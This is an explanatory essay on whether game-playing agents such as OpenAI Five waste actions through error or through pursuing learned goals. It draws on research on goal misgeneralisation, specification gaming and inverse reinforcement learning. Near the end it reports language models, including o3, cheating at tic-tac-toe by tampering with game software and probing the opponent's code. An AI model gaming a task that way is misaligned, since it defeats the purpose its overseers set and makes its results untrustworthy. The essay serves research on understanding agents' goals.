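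The follow-up paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why extra steps are useful. It describes parts of the network's memory that mark the direction a box will leave each square. The network extends these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few moves, so a different route can take over. A long or awkward route therefore needs more rounds of computation.

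The network must also keep its unfinished plan from one step to the next, or pacing would be useless. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped these parts of the memory from carrying information between steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other parts reduced that share by 10.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the circles deliberate, which can mislead because they also concluded that the network doesn't represent the fact that it is pacing. They trained another probe to detect whether the network was in a circle, and it did poorly, with an F1 score of 31% compared with 13% for always answering yes. Circling can gain time even if the network has no internal record of that purpose.

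Not all the circles gain time. In a smaller version of the network, adding thinking steps removed only about 60% of the early circles, and the researchers think more of its circles were accidental. The main network also walks in circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable. Every remaining step carries the same 0.1 penalty, so its choice of moves no longer affects its score, just as losing a knight doesn't affect the result for a chess program that will win either way.

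The Sokoban result also doesn't transfer directly to wasted spells. The original network had to move to gain time, whereas a Dota 2 hero can stand still. If OpenAI Five's networks benefited from extra computation, they could have had it without using mana.

### Inventing a purpose for a blunder

An imaginative observer can find a purpose for any blunder. A spell cast at bare ground might scare off a hidden enemy, and a badly placed ward might mislead one. Strong opponents are especially tempted to think this way. After OG's defeat, its player JerAx said in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI* that when the agents attacked, "you think 'it must know something that I don't'", but then you realize that maybe it wasn't that smart at times.

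The Sokoban network also makes plain mistakes. On one level it keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. No better plan emerges, which counts against the explanation that it is pacing to gain time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues present it as a trivial failure.

The wand rule is a more convincing explanation for the razes than an invented purpose because it existed before anyone needed it to explain the bot. The rule depends on whether enemies can see the caster, so it gives the bot a reason to cast from out of sight but not to cast at random, which accounts for what Sumail noticed. The explanation also makes a testable prediction that the bot would have less reason to hide if its opponents never owned a wand.

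In Sokoban, the researchers changed how much time the network had, and later the penalty for standing still. The circles changed as the explanation predicted, so the researchers didn't have to guess the network's purpose from its path.

The inventory explanation also fits the game's rules, because a hero has a limited number of slots. But nobody has published a comparison of how often the agents used smoke and dust when their slots were full and when they had room. If the agents used these items just as often when they had room, freeing a slot can't be the main reason.

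## Goals the agent learned that the reward did not state

OpenAI Five's reward table shows what the agent was rewarded for in training, but not necessarily what it learned to pursue. If two goals earn the same reward in every training game, training can't favour one over the other, and the agent may learn the unintended one. The difference shows only in a new situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

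### Capable play towards the wrong goal

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which an agent in a new situation still has the abilities that the intended task requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal. The agent counts as having those abilities if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. The definition doesn't require the network to contain a representation of its goal.

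In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and lost reward at one sphere after another. This was goal misgeneralisation, because the agent could still navigate well but used that skill to pursue the wrong goal. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost the skill itself and got stuck near the top of the map.

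A faulty reward is a different problem from misgeneralisation. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by how the agent scores. An agent with a faulty reward scores well by doing something unwanted, while an agent that misgeneralises scores badly on the reward that trained it. The boat that circled in CoastRunners outscored human players because circling earned points, whereas the sphere agent did worse than an agent moving at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists the two problems as separate causes of unwanted goals.

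### Keys that open nothing

Koch and colleagues first explicitly demonstrated the problem in deep reinforcement learning, and one of their examples closely resembles wasting items. An agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and opening chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

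The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it started trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the game.

Koch and colleagues say only "routinely" and don't report a rate or how much reward the agent lost. With their discount of 0.999 per step, a 20-step detour for a useless key lowers the value of the remaining chest by only about 2%. Chasing the inventory display is much worse, because the agent never opens the chest.

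Shah and colleagues built a game in which the surplus item is a shield. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Picking up a shield earns nothing. One group of agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step test games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games.

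These short-game agents did eat some apples, so their goal seems to have been somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained this way picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

In both games, a spectator who saw only the test would say that the agent hadn't understood what the item was for. Someone who also knew the training conditions could see why the agent valued it. Reading the reward code wouldn't have explained this, because the code rewarded chests and apples all along.

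### How rare the telling situations can be

The keys-and-chests agent never trained in mazes with too many keys. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of including such mazes, using a simpler version of the game. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the others had 10 keys and 3 chests, so the agent could never open more than three chests in either. With ordinary training, agents still collected too many keys unless the mazes with surplus keys made up at least about 10% of the total.

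Their explanation is similar to the earlier one about small losses. Scale the reward so that the best possible result in a maze is at most 1 and the worst is 0. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the wrong goal loses reward. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then falls short of the best average result by at most

$$\alpha\times 1+(1-\alpha)\times 0=\alpha.$$

If training gets only within $\varepsilon$ of the best result, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. This proves that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. It also makes the competence reading and the objective reading harder to separate, because imperfect training allows the agent to end up with the wrong goal.

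Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training mazes by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result in a maze. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in exactly the mazes that expose it, so the program trains it on more of those. With exact regret figures, the most flexible version of this method worked in all three of their games, even when only 0.001% of the original mazes distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. But in the keys and chests game, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible result from the agent's own past play. That estimate is poor if the agent has seldom opened all three chests.

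### Past the coin to the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the far right. Only the coin earns reward. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, dodging the obstacles competently.

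The agent sometimes ran into the coin on the way, so it was unclear whether the coin attracted it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and added a test in which the coin was invisible. The agents earned almost the same reward as with a visible coin, so they had probably been hitting it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun named after the game, treats its ordinary agent's 3.63% advantage with similar caution, because the agent may only have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

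Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The larger this share, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test, and even 2% made a large difference. Shah and colleagues found that agents learned to fetch the coin from anywhere in the level even when its position in training varied only within the last fifth.

Fixing the same kind of failure required about 10% of levels to be unusual in one game and much less in another. In a third game, studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies on a dish, and 1% was enough. There seems to be no general figure that applies to Dota 2.

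The CoinRun agent had learned something more complicated than "reach the end of the level". Like OpenAI Five's network, its network both chose actions and estimated future reward. Koch and colleagues found that the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall passable. The estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it and continued to the right in all 114 cases. The agent estimated reward as if its goal were to reach the wall, but acted as if its goal were to move right. An agent's reward estimates are therefore an unreliable guide to the goal of its actions.

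### Is reward the agent's goal?

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target, a claim that the forum post *two notions of a goal* discusses. On his view, it is a mistake to say that a trained agent "wants" reward and was confused about where to find it.

The case for this starts from how the training works. In the kind of training that OpenAI Five and the CoinRun agent went through, the program changes the network's parameters $\theta$ after an action roughly in proportion to

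$$A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $A$ is how much better the result was than expected. The second factor is the direction that makes the action more probable. Reward appears only in $A$, where it determines how far and which way the parameters move. It strengthens whatever led to the action, which in CoinRun could be a response to the coin, to the wall or just to open space on the right. None of these has to involve a thought about reward. Once training has stopped, as it had for OpenAI Five during its matches, the network chooses actions without any further influence from reward.

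Some learning methods provably reach the best policy if the agent tries every action often enough in every situation. Such an agent would behave as though reward were its goal, whatever happened inside the network. But no agent comes close to meeting that condition in Dota 2, and the proof doesn't cover situations that never occur in training.

Training favours agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward, such as the end of the level, as much as agents that pursue reward itself. This is a problem for the argument that training should favour agents that pursue reward because it keeps those that earn the most.

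A stronger objection is that the argument doesn't fit every kind of agent. AlphaZero compares possible moves while it plays, using predictions of who will win. It seems natural to call winning its goal, which is also what its training rewarded. The argument works best for networks that go straight from a situation to an action, as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did.

The sphere agent offers some evidence for Turner's side. It received its past reward as an input, so it could in principle have detected that following the new bot was losing it points, but it still followed the bot. However, this is only one agent, and nothing in its training had taught it to leave a partner that led it to lose points.

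If the argument is right, OpenAI's penalty for spent mana shows which way training pushed the agent, but not which goal it learned. The agent could therefore have learned a goal that wasting spells serves. But the argument gives no reason to expect this, because reward can just as easily strengthen a thoughtless habit.

### A wasted spell as a goal or a habit

The hypothetical hero that aims spells at the place where an enemy disappeared is a case of goal misgeneralisation only if the habit helped the hero win in self-play but fails against humans. If the hero also wasted most of these spells in self-play, training was already discouraging the habit, and an ordinary error would be the better explanation. OpenAI published no comparison of wasted spells in self-play and in games against humans.

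To count as pursuing a goal, the hero would also have to be good at it. Even in parts of the map where it had rarely fought, it might walk around a cliff to get into range, or hold back a short-range spell and use one that reaches the spot. If it had only a fixed habit, the disappearance would trigger whichever spell was ready, even one that couldn't hit anyone standing there.

Koch and colleagues tried to make this contrast precise. Their test compares how well two explanations predict a path through a grid. The path could come from either an agent heading for some square or a "device" that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. For paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it gave 0.07. But the researchers had scripted these paths,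 and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large games. The test also requires a list of possible goals, which is much harder to write for Dota 2 than for squares on a grid.

The boundary is disputed partly because people use different standards. Koch and colleagues count something as a goal if it helps to predict what the agent does, so "move right" qualifies, although one could also call it a habit of pressing one button. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when either the goal or the lava moved. The work presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent that gets stuck looks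 more like one that has lost its skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

Recent experiments suggest that learned preferences can be fairly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then put them in mazes with two objects, a choice they had never faced in training. A single score for each object, calculated separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs left out of the calculation. This consistency rules out random behaviour, but a simple habit of heading for anything cross-shaped would also produce it.

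It is harder to predict which feature an agent will learn. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, and when it had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always chose the star. But Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Their model gives each feature a weight for how readily the network learns it. For example, if an agent has learned to find a red cross, and shape has a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, a blue cross gets $2^2/(2^2+1^2)=80\%$ of the red cross's value and a red ring gets 20%.

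Most of the agents later trained on a second object, and they still valued features of the first. This could matter for OpenAI Five, whose developers kept the same network while changing the game and the agent's controls. The agent might have kept using items in a way that had made sense under earlier conditions. The experiment used small mazes and one training run for each sequence of objects, so this is a possibility to check rather than an explanation.

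A network's internal activity can show that an agent has more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent in mazes with cheese. The researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without the cheese. The agent ignored the cheese when they subtracted this difference as it moved. The same subtraction worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. They could also strengthen the agent's attraction to the top right corner by adding the activity associated with having a path there.

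Koch and colleagues described their maze agent as ignoring the cheese and going to the corner. The later result suggests instead that the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner competed, since the cheese must have had some influence in order to lose it. An agent that clumps its wards could likewise have learned to value both a good view of the map and an empty item slot, with the balance changing from moment to moment.

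## Why watching the play cannot settle the question

An agent that clumps its wards may be seeking a view of the map and going about it badly, or it may be seeking an empty item slot and getting one efficiently. To explain the wards, a spectator must work out both what the agent pursues and how well it pursues it, but the play shows only the combined result. The argument that watching can't separate the two has three premises:

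1. An agent's policy depends on its objective and on its skill at pursuing that objective.
2. Watching the agent play reveals, at best, its policy.
3. Many combinations of objective and skill produce the same policy.

If all three premises are true, even a spectator who had watched every possible game couldn't tell which combination was real. Premise 2 overstates what a spectator can know, because nobody sees enough games to learn what an agent does in rare situations. Premise 1 is open to doubt, since a network may have habits and no objective, but that only adds another possible explanation of the same play. Most of the dispute is about premise 3.

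### Rewards that excuse any play

Researchers call the attempt to work out a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. If the policy takes action $\pi(s)$ in situation $s$, the reward $R$ must satisfy

$$Q_R(s,\pi(s))\ge Q_R(s,a)$$

for every situation and every available action $a$, where $Q_R$ assumes that the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. This is the earlier test for an error, applied to the whole policy at once.

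A reward of zero for everything fits any play. Every action then has a value of zero, so even an agent that casts all its spells at the grass is playing optimally. Any other constant reward also fits if the agent can't affect how long the game lasts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes, mentions this condition. If the agent can affect the length, a positive constant reward favours long games. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward.

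Amin and Singh consider some of this ambiguity harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as counting money in cents instead of dollars changes nothing. The ambiguity is more serious when two rewards both explain an agent's behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. An experimenter can remove this second kind by choosing the agent's environments, as a psychologist does by rearranging the walls of a mouse's maze. Amin and Singh prove that a few well-chosen environments are enough if the experimenter can arrange them freely.

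Their proof assumes that the agent plays optimally in each environment. With a wasted spell, that is exactly what we want to find out.

### Three agents that play identically

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by its reward $R$ and its planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner can be perfect, biased or very poor.

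Take the policy of any agent, including all its wasted spells, and suppose for simplicity that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that at least three very different agents would have this policy:

- **A perfect planner with a tailored reward.** The reward $R_\pi$ pays 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other. A planner that always picks the best-paid action reproduces the policy.
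- **An indifferent planner with no reward.** The reward is zero, and the planner produces this policy whatever the reward is.
- **An anti-rational planner with the reversed reward.** The reward $-R_\pi$ pays −1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. The planner always picks the worst-paid action, which is again the policy's own.

The proof only requires checking that each pair produces $\pi$. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it also shows that any reward is compatible with any policy.

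The perfect planner, which is the extreme case of the objective reading, never makes a mistake by its own reward, while the anti-rational planner, the extreme case of the competence reading, makes the worst possible mistake by its own reward at every step. Yet recordings of their play would be identical. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the tailored reward can cover every situation in all of them.

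### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Our usual preference for simpler explanations does not rule out these contrived pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by this measure the contrived pairs are among the simplest.

To see why, take the shortest program that produces any planner and reward compatible with the policy. One more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns it into a program for the policy itself. A few more lines then produce a contrived pair, such as "pay 1 if the action is the one the policy takes" and "choose the best-paid action". If $K$ is the length of the shortest program, then

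$$K(\text{contrived pair})\le K(\text{simplest pair})+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of those few extra lines in a reasonable programming language. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and its reward takes hardly any code either. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an agent that tries to win from one that tries to lose and gets everything backwards.

The inequality doesn't prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, at least for humans, because it has to specify which decisions are biased and by how much. One can object that a complicated explanation may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. A similar argument would also seem to count against simplicity in physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, and few physicists would give up simplicity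 for that reason. This is a good objection, but it doesn't help much with the reversed pair, which is almost as short as the sensible one, however short that is.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't get them from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, for instance that somebody who loses at chess was not trying to lose.

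### A spell cast in 5% of chances

The same problem arises with two far more ordinary agents. Suppose a hero has many chances to cast a spell at a target that isn't there, and takes 5% of them. Each cast lowers the probability of winning by $d=0.003$, as in the earlier invented example.

The noisy agent has only the goal of winning, but its choices are imprecise. It follows the softmax rule from the earlier discussion of entropy, with a noise level $t$:

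$$P(\text{cast})=\frac{1}{1+e^{d/t}}.$$

With $t=0.00102$, it casts in 5% of its chances.

The exact agent always takes the action that is best by its own objective, which is the probability of winning plus a small taste for casting, $x$. This taste varies from moment to moment and can be negative. The agent casts exactly when $x>d$. If $x$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, with a scale of 0.00102, then

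$$P(x>d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{d/0.00102}}.$$

Both agents follow the same formula, so they match in other situations too. If an empty cast loses only 0.001, both agents take 27% of their chances to cast, and if it loses 0.01, they take about 0.005%. They also win equally often, even though the competence reading is true of the noisy agent and the objective reading of the exact agent.

Economists have long used models like the exact agent. These models assume that people choose the best option but have private reasons that change from one occasion to the next, so their choices look random to an observer (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If the private reasons follow a particular distribution, the choices obey the softmax rule, which machine-learning researchers usually derive from a bonus for randomness. Rawat and Rust show that the two approaches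 also match over long sequences of decisions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that two methods can produce the same policy while giving different meanings to the reward and the noise.

$x$ might seem to vary at random but depend on something in the network's input that spectators overlook, such as the health of a hero elsewhere on the map. A taste that varied this way would differ from noise, because if the program always took the agent's most probable action, the noisy agent would stop casting at absent targets and the exact agent would continue.

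### What extra assumptions and extra games can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann let planners err in any way at all. An analyst who limits the possible errors can learn more. Suppose every agent follows the softmax rule, with a fixed noise level $t$ and a taste for casting $k$ that never varies. To cast in 5% of chances when $d=0.003$, an agent needs $k=0.003-2.94\,t$. Many combinations satisfy this, but they differ when an empty cast costs less:

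| Noise $t$ | Taste for casting $k$ | Casts when $d=0.003$ | Casts when $d=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 5% | 74% |
| 0.00102 | 0 | 5% | 27% |
| 0.002 | −0.0029 | 5% | 13% |

The noisiest agent dislikes casting and still wastes as many spells as the others when $d=0.003$. An analyst could tell the three agents apart from recordings of both kinds of situation. To do this in Dota 2, though, the analyst would need to know how much harm an empty cast does in each situation, and nobody can calculate that exactly. The analyst would also have to be right about the form of the errors. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), if the agent doesn't choose as the model assumes, the method still yields a reward, but it may not be the agent's own. For instance, OpenAI Five dropped wards in its direction of travel, which may have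 been a side effect of the shared output. An analyst who assumed softmax noise could mistake this for a preference for wards along the route.

Even a known noise level leaves some ambiguity, because an action can pay off immediately or later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents with an entropy bonus of known size $\lambda$. They prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, one can assign the situations any values $v(s)$ at all and find exactly one reward that fits both:

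$$R(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

The terms with $v$ are a potential-based shaping reward with $\Phi=-v$, and this kind of reward never changes the best policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore concludes that behaviour determines the reward only up to such a potential.

If we set $v$ to zero, the reward for the 5% caster is $\lambda\ln0.05$ for casting and $\lambda\ln0.95$ for holding. With $\lambda=0.00102$, the reward for casting is 0.003 lower. An agent whose rewards don't depend on who wins would therefore play just like one that limits its casting in order to win, if it received an immediate penalty of 0.003 for an empty cast and suitable rewards for everything else.

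Cao and colleagues show that an analyst can recover an agent's reward, up to a constant, after seeing it act on that reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. A higher discount factor, which means a longer horizon, makes later benefits count for more but leaves immediate ones unchanged. OpenAI Five trained with horizons from 60 to 840 seconds, but its skill changed too. The proof assumes that the agent plays optimally at each horizon, apart from known randomness.

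What an agent's play reveals also depends on its opponent. Suppose an enemy hides behind a corner half the time. One agent gains 1 if a spell cast there hits him and loses 1 if it misses, while another gains and loses nothing either way. Casting is worth zero on average to both, so they cast equally often. We can tell them apart only by watching them play an enemy who hides there more or less often. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. They prove that in some games, a first player who sees responses to only one fixed strategy may be unable to choose well, even with unlimited data. A player who varies its strategy to test the other learns more, and its loss from what it still doesn't know roughly halves each time it plays four times as many rounds.

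Teammates can add to the ambiguity. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents that care partly about each other's rewards, as OpenAI Five's heroes did under the team spirit setting, and finds that inferring their rewards requires observing them in several groups. OpenAI Five played with many line-ups and against thousands of opponents, which should help. But the responding player in Bergerault and colleagues' model computes a new response to each strategy, whereas OpenAI Five's network had stopped learning before its public matches. It may have kept responding as if it were facing the opponents from its training.

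Even knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that correctly predicts the results of two treatments and aims for the best average result. Treatment A succeeds in 40% of patients and B in 60%. The doctors then want to use the AI on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. If the AI has an accurate model of the disease, it predicts 20% success for A and 80% for B. But another model fits the same data and predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices which treatment it will pick.

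In 2023, Skalse and Abate considered a similar lack of evidence about an agent's rewards. Bellot and colleagues give a formula for when past behaviour at least rules out some choices in a new situation. This is more likely if the situation was common in training. For Dota 2, this suggests that we can learn more from self-play about how an agent will act in ordinary fights than about how it will respond to a human's unusual tactic.

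### What the reward code settles

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about humans, whose rewards nobody can look up. OpenAI published its reward table, which contains no tailored or reversed reward. The table answers much of the question about the coded reward, although one still has to estimate whether casting an ability brings some later benefit.

Knowing the reward also makes it easier to study mistakes. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), researchers simulated drivers that overlook some of what is on the road. They created 215 combinations of these biases, generated 80 drives for each, and reliably recovered the biases from the drives. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using examples with known rewards to learn how rewards lead to behaviour.

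But the researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to pursue the assumed reward, whereas a trained network may not pursue its coded reward. An analyst who assumed that the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the coin would conclude that it was oddly bad at noticing coins. Similarly, someone who assumes that OpenAI Five pursued its coded reward will count every departure from that reward as a lapse of skill, including any caused by a different learned goal.

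Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what is missing. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his behaviour, that he is ahead. These goals are opposites, but both lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the variables mean what their names suggest, but a neural network's parameters have no such names. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, but only if we assume that she is reasonably rational.

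### Surprising solutions and winning records

DeepMind researchers Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss a related difficulty in *Specification gaming*, where they compare two surprising solutions. One is Move 37, which astonished Go experts in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol and proved pivotal. The other comes from a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

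This remark has two limits. First, anyone who knows that the designers wanted a stack can see that flipping the block was wrong. The two solutions differ in whether the reward captured what the designers wanted, and neither the agent's skill nor its score shows that. Second, both solutions worked by the standard of their reward. A wasted spell may not work by any standard, so a spectator has three explanations to consider: an ingenious move, an exploited reward, and a plain blunder.

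Spectators often try to settle this by pointing to the result: the agent wins, so it must have meant to do that. A single win says very little about a single habit. Suppose an agent wins 90.3% of its games if a certain habit helps it, and 89.7% if the habit hurts. A spectator who starts out undecided and then sees the agent win should raise the probability that the habit helps from 50% to

$$\frac{0.903}{0.903+0.897}\approx50.2\%.$$

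As with the early buybacks, more wins won't settle it without similar games for comparison.

An agent's win rate limits how much harm its mistakes can have done in total. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games, so its mistakes in a game together lowered its chance of beating those opponents by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. The true limit is looser, because OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins. Within a 0.6-point limit, an agent could average at most two mistakes a game that each lower its chance of winning by 0.3 points, but 200 that each lower it by 0.003 points. The record is therefore good evidence against frequent, serious blunders but hardly any evidence against frequent, trivial ones, which most of the wasted spells and wards appear to be.

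We can't tell from the record what the agent was trying to do, either. The perfect, indifferent and anti-rational planners all have the same policy, so they win the same share of their games.

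## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

Experimenters can change the agent, its reward or the game, and check whether the waste changes too. The explanations for a wasted spell predict different results, but the result of most single tests will fit at least two of them. OpenAI published no experiment of this kind on OpenAI Five's wasted spells or wards.

### Blocking the action

Researchers could have two copies of the same trained agent play each other, with an action mask that forbids one copy from using a certain spell when no enemy is in sight. They would record who wins and how much coded reward each side earns. OpenAI already filtered out impossible actions, so the test would need one more rule and no new training.

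It would also need many games. If the copies are equally good, the share of $n$ games that one of them wins has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. After 10,000 games that is 0.5 percentage points, so a win rate of 51% is two standard errors from 50%. But if the blocked copy's true win rate is 51%, about half of such matches will end below 51%, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 20,000 games. An improvement of 0.3 points takes about 111,000 games to reach two standard errors. These are too many games to play against humans, but few compared with the 85 million games' worth of play that Rerun used.

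The match has four possible outcomes:

| Blocked copy's win rate | Blocked copy's coded reward | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The action was an error by both standards |
| Up | Not up | The reward favoured the action, or hardly registered the harm |
| Not up | Up | The action lost reward but didn't hurt the chance of winning |
| Not up | Not up | The action made no difference, or it had a benefit that the observer missed |

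"Not up" means either unchanged or lower. If both figures fall, the action was useful. The improvement from zeroing 128 parameters belongs in the second row, because the agent won more while its shaped reward apparently stayed about the same.

That row is easy to misread, because a reward that seems unchanged may just have been measured too roughly to show a change. The rewards for winning and losing differed by 10, so, ignoring discounting, raising the win rate by one percentage point adds 0.1 to the expected reward. If the total reward varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 20, its average over 10,000 games has a standard error of 0.2, which is enough to hide that gain.

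The mask can give misleading results even when it doesn't block good guesses about hidden enemies. An agent that has always thrown its spell away may not have learned how to use one it has saved, so blocking the cast may not help until the agent has trained with the mask for a while. The result also depends on the opponent. If the agent learned to aim at the place where an enemy disappeared, blocking the habit should hurt it against its training opponents but help it against humans who keep running.

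### Replaying a single decision

A more precise version of the test saves the game just before one cast and plays it out many times from there, with and without the cast. Gerson and Aditya did something similar with language models in a study on the Alignment Forum. Their models played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a strong program. A win added 10 points, and a draw or loss took away 1. A model could buy a hint that revealed the best move, or cheat by tampering with the game's software.

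To measure the effect of an action $a_i$, they let the model continue many times from just after it and many times from just before it, where the model might choose differently. If $m$ is the outcome of interest, the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[m\mid a_0,\dots,a_i]-\mathbb{E}[m\mid a_0,\dots,a_{i-1}].$$

They measured the share of hints among all runs that ended in either a hint or cheating. They examined four runs by OpenAI's o3, with 20 continuations from each point. In the two runs where o3 had cheated, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt failed and gave o3 no information, so a spectator might have called it wasted, but it made cheating more likely. In one of the other runs, o3 went straight to a practice game, and the share of hints rose from about 0.5 to 0.8.

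With 20 continuations, a change of 0.3 is only about two standard errors, and the researchers were looking for the largest change among several actions, so the result could be luck. All four runs agreed, which makes luck less likely. But the researchers couldn't say why a failed attempt had this effect, and they found no clear pattern in GPT-5 with the same method.

The method carries over well to game agents, because their developers can save the entire game along with the network's memory. But the effects are small, and detecting a loss of 0.003 in the chance of winning would take over 220,000 continuations with the cast and as many without it. Finding out whether the hero has its spell ready for the next fight takes far fewer, though that doesn't tell us how much the spell would have mattered.

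### Changing the price

Gerson and Aditya also varied the number of points deducted for a hint, with 20 runs at each setting. As the deduction increased, GPT-5, o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints and cheated more. When a hint deducts 11 points, a win with one hint scores −1, the same as a loss, and all three models almost never took one. Three weaker models often did. It is worth checking that an agent responds sensibly to deductions before using its response to infer what it wants.

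If the strong models cared only about points, they should have cheated even when a hint lost them only a few points, because cheating lost them none. Gerson and Aditya suggest that something else, perhaps a bias against cheating, discouraged them from cheating, but they didn't identify it.

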